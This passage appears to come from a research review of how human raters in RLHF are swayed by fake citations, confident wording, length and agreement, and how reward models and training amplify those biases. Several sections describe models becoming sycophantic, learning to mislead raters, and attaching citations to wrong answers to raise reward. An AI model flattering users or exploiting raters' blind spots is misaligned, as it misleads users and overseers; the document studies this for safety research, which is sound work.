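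The language models' ratings barely changed with the label, and no difference between two labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three models rated human-labelled comments slightly above AI-labelled ones, whether the comments were sound or fallacious, so they may have a small bias that the test could not confirm. Nahar and colleagues warn against concluding that models are unbiased in general, and cite other research in which authorship labels shifted models' judgments of trustworthiness. The models were also more lenient than people towards appeals to nature and tradition. If those differences replicate, a mixed panel of people and models would have less correlated errors than a panel of only people or only models.

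### Citations that do not support the answer

Raters who compare chatbot answers rarely see an authorship label, since a model wrote both answers, but they do see the sources that the answers cite. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on the Chatbot Arena site, comparing pairs of answers from models that can search the web. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds of preferring an answer depended on features such as how many more sources it cited than its rival. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an advantage of one unit on their normalised scale would raise an answer's expected share of votes from 50% to about 55% if the two answers were otherwise equal.

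To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers used language models to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and judge whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra approval (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

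Voters would have had to open and read the cited pages to spot many of the irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues looked through these citations and found pages on loosely related topics, invented connections, and claims that differed subtly from the source.

These coefficients are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer answers have more room for citations of every kind, and the same voters favoured longer answers, so part of the 0.27 may reflect a preference for length or thoroughness. Contradictions may show no effect only because such claims were too rare to measure one.

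The voters didn't simply defer to prestigious sources. After accounting for the number of citations, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071), and answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better (between 0.057 and 0.073). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone wants news. In one example, about sports, voters preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages and had more recent information to one that cited Wikipedia. Here the type of source may have reflected a real difference between the answers.

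Randomised experiments avoid the problem of length by adding citations to otherwise identical text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults search results on nine topics, including gun control, vaccine schedules and inflation. All the text came from Google's AI-written search summaries. Some participants saw it with reference links and others without. The researchers also randomised whether the links were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Participants rated the result on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness.

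Reference links raised trust and made people more willing to share the result with a friend, and invalid links did so just as much as valid ones. People shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people without them, but this extra checking didn't lead them to distrust the invalid references. Links had a stronger effect on people without a college degree and on those who had never worked in technology. They significantly raised trust in answers about AI and jobs, police oversight and inflation, but had no significant effect on the other six topics, including gun control, immigration and climate change. People may already hold firm views on those six, though Li and Aral did not test that explanation.

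It is a mistake to treat a reference that supports nothing as evidence. Trusting the text with fake references isn't necessarily a mistake about the content, since the text was the same with real ones. But treating invented references as evidence could lead a rater to choose a false answer that has them over a true answer without references.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website and rate their trust in each of GPT-4's short answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either valid or random. Valid citations were the top results of a web search on the answer, and random ones came from other participants' questions. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address.

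In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment, but Ding and colleagues conclude that even random ones raised trust compared with no citations. The gains were small, and uncited answers already averaged 7.73 on a ten-point scale. The test for the number of citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

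Ding and colleagues also recorded whether people checked the citations. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or about 10%. Among the answers they checked, those with random citations averaged 7.55, no better than answers without citations. Checking took little effort and seems to have removed the advantage of the random citations. The people who checked also trusted the answers less overall. Ding and colleagues think this is because sceptical people are more likely to check, but the data don't rule out that seeing the addresses made people more sceptical.

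The two experiments may disagree about fake citations because they used different kinds of fakes. Raters can see that a web address taken from an unrelated question doesn't belong, but they would have to look up an invented reference on the right topic to discover that it is fake. If that explains the difference, raters would penalize an answer less for more plausible fakes, which language models are good at producing.

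In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues attached fake references to answers and asked people and language models to compare the answers. Both were susceptible to these authority cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used their method to test model judges with three types of references made for the test: books, websites and quotations from famous people. Nahar and colleagues later found that language models' judgments stayed steady when authorship labels were used. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a label identifies who wrote an argument, while a reference looks like part of the evidence for it.

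### The AI system as the authority

Raters can also defer to the AI system itself. If they believe that a model usually knows more than they do, they have a reason to accept its answer before reading the argument. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, in which participants knew that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

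In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual knowledge questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants mostly answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. Recchia's team therefore ran new experiments with questions that few participants could answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language.

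In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 56% before the chat to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

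Each of the 192 participants answered exactly one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. By subtraction, participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. By Condorcet's theorem, if each person in a large crowd is right 38% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The 38% is an average over many questions, so a crowd could still do well on some of them. But generally, adding more raters of this kind would have made the model's errors harder to overturn.

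Participants were not completely credulous, and moved towards the model's answer about half as far when it was wrong as when it was right (0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds). Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer in that conversation. In 40 others, people had got the model to contradict itself, or had pieced together the right answer by questioning it from several angles. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

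Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. The researchers had not planned the analysis of those questions in advance, so the gain needs replicating. It is plausible, though, because considering the opposite is an established remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. These participants were also worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average. Someone who defers to the model with high confidence does well on that measure when the model is right three times out of four.

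When the answers disagree, an RLHF comparison is a little like the version with two arguments, because the rater sees two answers from the same model. If the model has learned something false, both answers will often repeat it, and the rater sees no case against it.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions in the same four fields. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer (again right 75% of the time) and its reasoning, and updated their probability. They then researched the question online for around 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer.

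The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the lists judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped more. More worryingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong. This also happened among 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in an answer's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, if a legal answer gets four points of law right and misapplies a fifth, someone who verifies the first four will feel reassured.

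However, the design doesn't isolate confirmation bias. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may be ones where the easiest web pages to find are misleading, in which case research would push people towards the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare the participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They recruited such a group, but it had only ten people. It scored 73%, about the same as the others.

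That small group is still informative because its members' scores varied so much. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, against 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer without the lists. If each person in the latter group had been right on a random 74% of the 48 questions, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests that they were mostly right and wrong on the same questions, probably because GPT-4's answer largely determined theirs. Raters who share one AI assistant would probably show the same pattern. The ten people who researched independently made varied errors, so pooling their answers would probably have improved accuracy more than pooling those of people who saw GPT-4's answer.

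Recchia and colleagues worry that raters may defer to a model's answer without seeing it. Someone asked to judge whether a highly capable model is trustworthy can guess what the model would claim, and may start out inclined to believe it.

### Do paid raters behave the same way?

None of these experiments studied raters working on a production system, and the differences could make the effects of these cues larger or smaller. Ding's participants and Li and Aral's participants rated their trust in one answer at a time, whereas an RLHF rater chooses between two. A weak cue can decide that choice when the answers are otherwise hard to tell apart, and can have no effect when one is obviously better. Search Arena voters wrote their own prompts and knew what they wanted, while paid raters often judge answers to someone else's question. Half of the comments that Nahar's participants saw contained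 an error in reasoning, and the participants knew that the study was about such errors, whereas production raters get fewer warnings.

Raters who have seen many invented references may learn to distrust citations or stop looking at them. Developers can require raters to open every link and pay them for the time that takes. The closest evidence from production is that Anthropic's crowd workers preferred answers with dead links, but they worked under light instructions, so we can infer little from their behaviour about raters whose job is to verify.

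Recchia's freelancers are the closest example of well-paid, well-briefed raters. They had around 20 minutes per question, and some were offered a large bonus for accuracy, yet they were no more accurate than the model they were checking. Raters with a few minutes per item are unlikely to do better on questions as hard as these. But Recchia and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty, and many production items are easier.

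A developer could measure the effect by adding a useless citation to one answer in a random half of its live comparisons and counting how many choices change. Outside researchers can't do this without access to the rating system. Li and Aral similarly complain that only the owners of search engines can run such experiments on real users, and they think the owners are unlikely to publish the results.

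## How far do confidence, length and agreement sway raters?

Even if a developer removes every source and byline from an answer, raters can still notice, without checking anything, its tone, its length and whether it agrees with the user. Each of these features is sometimes a reasonable sign of quality, so relying on one isn't always an error.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident answers sounded and counted the factual errors that raters noticed. Five models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. They wrote most answers under a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use simple language; or to use long words and technical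 terms.

Native English speakers on Prolific then looked for errors in the 1,500 answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the percentages with errors were:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters' count | Factual errors, researchers' count | Misstates the prompt, raters' count | Misstates the prompt, researchers' count |
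|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The researchers found twice as many factual errors in authoritative answers as in uncertain ones, but raters flagged a third as many. If every error raters flagged was real, they caught about 9% of the factual errors in authoritative answers, 21% in answers with no special instruction and 57% in uncertain ones. Raters also flagged more errors in uncertain answers than in those with no special instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the uncertain ones. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the uncertain answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

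The researchers' counts are weaker evidence than the raters'. They cover only about 60 answers per instruction, so each percentage has a standard error of around five points, and the researchers had designed the experiment themselves. The raters' counts cover about 300 answers per instruction, so the gap between 2.2% and 7.1% is less likely to be due to chance. Complex language hardly changed the number of factual errors raters reported.

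Combining judgments didn't correct the raters' errors. Four people checked each answer, and Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict, splitting ties. By Condorcet's reasoning, this rule hides errors that most people miss. If each rater spots an error 20% of the time, independently of the others, the combined verdict includes it only about 10% of the time.

The experiment used models from 2023 and still needs repeating with current ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a similar tendency in several languages.

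### What a single quality score leaves out

Raters might still penalise factual errors when they notice them. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark ten types of error in 900 answers and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. They fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Four types, such as harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the data are weak evidence of how much raters mind them.

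The weight on factual errors may be low because raters care less about them, or because the error labels are noisy. Agreement between raters was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals (1 is perfect agreement), and noisy labels generally shrink a regression weight towards zero. The practical result for a developer is similar, because a false claim lowers an answer's rating only slightly in either case. The instructions also asked raters how happy they would be to receive the answer and didn't mention truth, so raters who rewarded pleasant falsehoods may have been following the instructions.

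First impressions also affected judgments about specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Asking about errors first seems to help: when raters had just looked for specific errors, their overall scores tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Part of that difference may only be raters staying consistent with their earlier answers.

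Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and the uncertain answers scored lowest. Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could go either way, since good answers may seem more assertive.

### When is confidence a fair sign?

A confident tone is informative if models sound surer when they are more likely to be right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a "palpable, but biased" relationship between models' confidence and their accuracy, so a rater who prefers the answer with more stated confidence is using real information.

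The tone of an answer is often a poor guide to its quality. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models hedged little because they prioritized decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In one of those studies, models reported 94% confidence in their explanations on average, regardless of the explanations' quality. Raters can't use certainty to choose between answers if nearly all of them sound certain. In Hosking's experiment, a single hidden sentence was enough to change the tone.

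Preferring confident wording is an error when the wording comes from an instruction or from a habit the model picked up in training. Confident wording can be a useful cue when it reflects the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the default explanations. After the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

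### Length, with quality held constant

Hosking's raters gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 participants rated responses as either text or audio. Longer responses earned higher ratings in both, but the effect was about 40% larger in text. Both results are correlations, and the longer answers may have been better. The difference between text and audio is weak evidence that something other than content matters, though listening to a long answer may just be more tiring than skimming one.

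The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of length. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Because participants were judging whether the answer was right, their added confidence was a mistake rather than a matter of taste.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Some pairs contain an answer and a padded version of it, with more elaboration but no new facts. Others contain a complete answer and a shorter version that is cut off. A judge who cares only about length picks the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one who cares about quality picks the complete answer over the cut-off one but is indifferent to the padding or dislikes it. The judges in this test were language models. Three of them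 picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time but also leaned towards the padded ones, which suggests that they respond to quality to some extent but are also biased towards length. Developers could use the same test on people.

Measuring the effect of formatting would also require showing raters identical text with and without headings or bullet points. Such experiments on human raters seem to be scarce, so it isn't clear how much formatting sways them when the content is the same.

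People sometimes object to long responses. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), participants held spoken conversations with seven AI models, and excessive verbosity was among their main complaints, along with robotic speech and stilted flow. The right length depends on the request, so the rater guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ask for a separate rating of verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, and "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. An answer can be rated highly verbose because of either repetition or useful detail, so the rating doesn't measure quality.

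Rewarding length is reasonable when the extra material answers the question, and often when the user likes detail. It becomes an error when raters treat length as evidence of truth or safety. In the pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on the safety-critical criteria. This is evidence about pairwise preference in medicine more than about non-experts in particular. Still, a layperson can see which of two such answers is longer but usually can't tell which is safer.

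### Preferring the answer that sides with the user

Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false, is harder to study because agreeing with people is often right. The best-known experiment, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), avoids this difficulty by using only false beliefs. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, wrote a prompt in which a user states it and asks for comments. They paired each prompt with two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed as persuasively as possible. They chose the second by generating 4,096 sycophantic answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

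Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues ranked misconceptions as harder when Claude 2 rated them more likely to be true. They describe the share of sycophantic choices as "non-negligible".

The misconceptions were other people's, not the workers' own, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the workers' judgments more reliable. The experiment therefore tests whether outsiders can recognize a persuasive falsehood when they aren't being told they are right. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy. That would work for the easy misconceptions, where most people already choose the truth, but it would make the results worse on any item where fewer than half do.

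Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether raters favored agreement in ordinary training data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, using 23 features such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

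This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did. They used a language model to judge whether each claim by a user was valid, and to score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the user). The grader had matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92% of 299 test items. Their measure is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

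| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a dataset of judgments by people in five countries, who each chose among four answers. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers compared were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter people.

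The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is 23.4 points. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so an answer that excuses the user's behaviour often excuses the voter's. That might explain the size of the gap, but the datasets also differ in models, instructions and topics. In addition, a language model decided which moral claims were invalid, and some voters would presumably disagree with its judgments.

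### What users think of AI that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people get advice from AI about conflicts with others, and some of them got a sycophantic version. Sycophantic advice raised people's ratings of the answers' quality (regression coefficient 0.375), their trust in the AI's competence (0.294) and morals (0.307), and their willingness to use it again (0.506). It also made them more convinced that they had been in the right (1.077, the largest effect) and less inclined to repair the relationship (−0.530).

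These users' ratings of quality therefore partly reflect how much the answer flattered them, and they may not be able to tell. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which users trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so asking these users about bias would wrongly reassure a developer. Conversations with agreeable models also made people more certain and more extreme in their views, and more inclined to think themselves more intelligent and empathetic than average.

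In another study, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise, Cheng's team found that preferred answers in four preference datasets were slightly but significantly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The two results are compatible because most comparisons in a training set don't involve the rater's own conduct, and many involve no disagreement.

Users with opposite beliefs reward opposite answers, so their errors might cancel on a single disputed question, as partisan distortions can in a politically balanced crowd. But all these users reward answers that agree with the person asking, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor that agreement whatever the topic.

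Agreement is a fair sign of quality when the user is right, or when the user is expressing a preference or describing an experience that nobody else can correct. Raters make an error when they prefer agreement with a claim that is false or poorly supported. Someone who knows the subject can tell these cases apart, but a non-expert who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeable answer is correct.

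### Judging a whole text by its average sentence

Raters can also go wrong in how they combine what they notice. Developers often ask whether a summary is faithful to its source, and they count it as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people instead approve a summary when most of its sentences are supported. They had only one verdict per summary and no record of the raters' reasoning, so they devised a statistical test that needs only those verdicts from the raters.

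A language model labels each sentence in a summary 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not. Each summary then gets two scores, the minimum and the mean of its labels. The minimum follows the strict rule and is 1 only if every sentence is supported. The mean is the fraction of supported sentences. Zhang and colleagues check which score correlates better with the human verdicts.

Suppose for the moment that the language model makes no mistakes. A strict rater's verdict always equals the minimum, so the correlation between them is 1. If a summary has $M$ sentences and each is supported with probability $p$, independently, the strict rater's correlation with the mean is

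$$\sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}}$$

which is always below 1. With three sentences and $p = 0.8$, it is 0.89. So if the human verdicts correlate with the mean at least as well as with the minimum, the raters cannot have been applying the strict rule.

Language models make mistakes, which affect the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary drops the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean by only a third. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated, for each dataset, the error rate at which a strict rater's two correlations would become equal. The test is valid only if the model's error rate is below this limit, which was 17.5% of sentences for one dataset and 32.2% for another. The other two had no limit below 50%. The researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand to estimate the actual error rates.

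The mean matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did for all five language models tested on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also looked for summaries that people had approved but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. They checked samples of the flagged sentences by hand and found that between 50% and 89% were unsupported, depending on the dataset.

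The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. One of the two datasets with uniform results, HaluEval, doesn't contain raters' verdicts. Its creators took existing news summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write false versions, so raters' habits can't explain the pattern there. On the other dataset, AggreFact-Other, a third score, which is 1 if any sentence is supported, did better than the mean for two of the five models. The error rates are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues state that even the confidence intervals fall below the limits, but on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit is 17.5%, their own figures show intervals that reach 22% or more for all five models.

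In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues used people's verdicts on single sentences and split those sentences into smaller claims. The mean did better in all ten combinations of model and dataset. One approved sentence described a resolution as having passed with unanimous support, but the source recorded only that the ayes had it. This evidence is more direct, although when the researchers checked 20 sentences that all five models had faulted, they confirmed an error in only nine.

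The test result also doesn't establish how the raters reached their verdicts. A rater who tries to apply the strict rule but overlooks each unsupported sentence 70% of the time can fail the test without any averaging. With three sentences and $p = 0.8$, this rater's verdicts correlate at 0.49 with the mean and 0.46 with the minimum. Hosking's raters missed most factual errors, which suggests that such oversight is common. A small gap between the two correlations doesn't rule out averaging either, because Zhang and colleagues showed by simulation that the gap can be tiny even when 60% of verdicts follow an averaging rule.

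The two explanations call for different fixes. If raters notice the bad sentence and forgive it, a developer can ask for a verdict on every sentence and apply the strict rule afterwards. If they never notice it, they will also approve it when they judge it on its own. Forgiving a slip is reasonable when raters are choosing the more useful of two long answers, but it is an error when the developer needs to know whether everything in a text is supported. In a summary of a patient's medication, for example, the one wrong sentence may be the dose.

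## What does a model learn from an error its raters share?

Developers fit a reward model to thousands of raters' choices and then train the language model on its scores, so a shared error does damage only if it carries through both steps. The made-up crowd from earlier shows how much of the error reaches the scores. When 40% of the raters are cue-followers, the right answer gets 82% of the votes if it has the citation and 42% if the wrong answer has it.

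### The citation earns a score of its own

Suppose a reward model gives an answer $c$ points for being right and $q$ points for having a citation. A right answer with the citation leads its rival by $c+q$. If the wrong answer has the citation, the right one leads by $c-q$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each lead equals the log-odds of the raters' choices:

$$c+q = \ln\frac{0.82}{0.18} = 1.52 \qquad\qquad c-q = \ln\frac{0.42}{0.58} = -0.32$$

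The solution is $c = 0.60$ for a correct answer and $q = 0.92$ for a citation, so a wrong answer with a citation outscores a right answer without one by 0.32 points. The careful raters had an effect, since correctness adds to the score, but a citation adds about half as much again. These scores don't depend on how often the citation is on the right answer, which here is 80% of items. If misleading items were rarer, the reward model would have fewer of them to learn from, but raters would still split 58 to 42 in favor of the wrong answer on each one.

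When 20% of raters follow the cue, which is below the 29% limit, the majority of a very large crowd is right on every item. A reward model trained only on the majority's verdicts could fit them all without giving the citation any credit. A model trained on single votes does give it credit, because raters choose correctly 76% of the time where the citation helps and 56% where it misleads. Correctness gets a weight of 0.70 and the citation 0.46, so a right answer without the citation still scores higher than a wrong answer with it.

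The number of raters per comparison matters, and it is often one. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, and each Chatbot Arena vote comes from a single visitor. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes human feedback as typically coming from individuals with limited time. A panel of three would change little. If 20% of raters follow the cue, the panel's majority verdict is right 85% of the time when the citation helps and 59% when it misleads. A model fitted to those verdicts gives correctness a score of 1.07 and the citation 0.71. Both scores are higher than with one rater, but the citation is still worth about two thirds as much as being right.

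### How training amplifies a small lead

A citation earns a score of 0.46, while correctness earns 0.70. Whether the citation score does harm depends on how hard the developer trains the language model to maximise these scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the effect of this training on agreement with users' false beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any behaviour.

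They assume that training finds the best trade-off between a high average reward and staying close to the starting model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much reward counts against closeness, so a larger $\beta$ means harder training. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the reward model scores it $r(y)$, the trained model gives it with probability

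$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times a weight $e^{\beta r}$, which grows with its reward $r$, divided by $Z$. The normaliser $Z$ is the average weight over the starting model's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now let $g(y)$ measure some behaviour, for example 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ after training is the starting model's average of $g \times e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ gives

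$$\text{change in average } g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own answers. It is positive when the answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than the rest. $Z$ is always positive, so the sign of the covariance alone decides whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

The citation example shows what this can do. Suppose that, on some question, half of the starting model's answers are right without a citation and half are wrong with one. On another question, all of its answers are wrong and half have a citation. Using the scores above, training produces these results:

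| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Wrong answers, 40% cue-followers | Wrong answers, 20% cue-followers | Answers with a citation on the question the model always gets wrong, 20% cue-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 44% | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 91% |
| 10 | 96% | 8% | 99% |

With 40% cue-followers and $\beta = 1$, the trained model is wrong 58% of the time, which matches the raters' own split. Harder training turns this slight lean towards wrong answers into a near-certainty, as a larger crowd did earlier. With 20% cue-followers, training pushes the model towards the right answer when it can produce one. When it can't, adding a citation is the only way left to increase its reward, so nearly all its wrong answers end up with one. The habit of a minority of raters therefore does little harm on questions the model can answer, but makes its mistakes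 harder to spot on the others.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average weight between answers that show it and answers that don't, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, there is almost no variation to amplify. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model will hardly become more sycophantic if it is sure of its facts whatever the user believes.

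When training is weak (small $\beta$), agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When training is strong (large $\beta$), a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can dominate. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Agreement grows at $\beta = 2$ but shrinks at $\beta = 3$, because the high-scoring correction gains weight faster than the agreeing answers as $\beta$ rises. Rare flattery with a very high score would have the opposite effect, and a developer who looked only at average scores would miss it.

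Developers can also apply a reward model without further training through best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The change in behaviour is then $N \times \mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a tiny difference in score has the same effect as a large one. In the example with 40% cue-followers, best-of-4 returns a wrong answer unless all four draws are right, so it is wrong 94% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, which makes the effect less extreme.

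### When raters' bias becomes a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues also ask which rater preferences make the reward favour agreement. They consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs the starting model would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. When it is positive, weak training makes the model more sycophantic. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

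A few sycophantic answers that raters reject almost unanimously can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose 65% of raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the corrections, but only one rater in a thousand prefers a tenth agreeing answer. Agreeing answers then win 58.5% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of preferring them are about −0.13, so weak training reduces agreement.

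Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they didn't test this. Such an effect may help explain the large preference for excusing users' conduct that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts.

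Their experiments test the link between reward and behaviour. They took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added a user's tentative guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

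Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-$N$ selection from a different model's answers made agreement more common on those prompts as $N$ grew, and less common on the others. After reinforcement learning, that second model also agreed with users more often than before.

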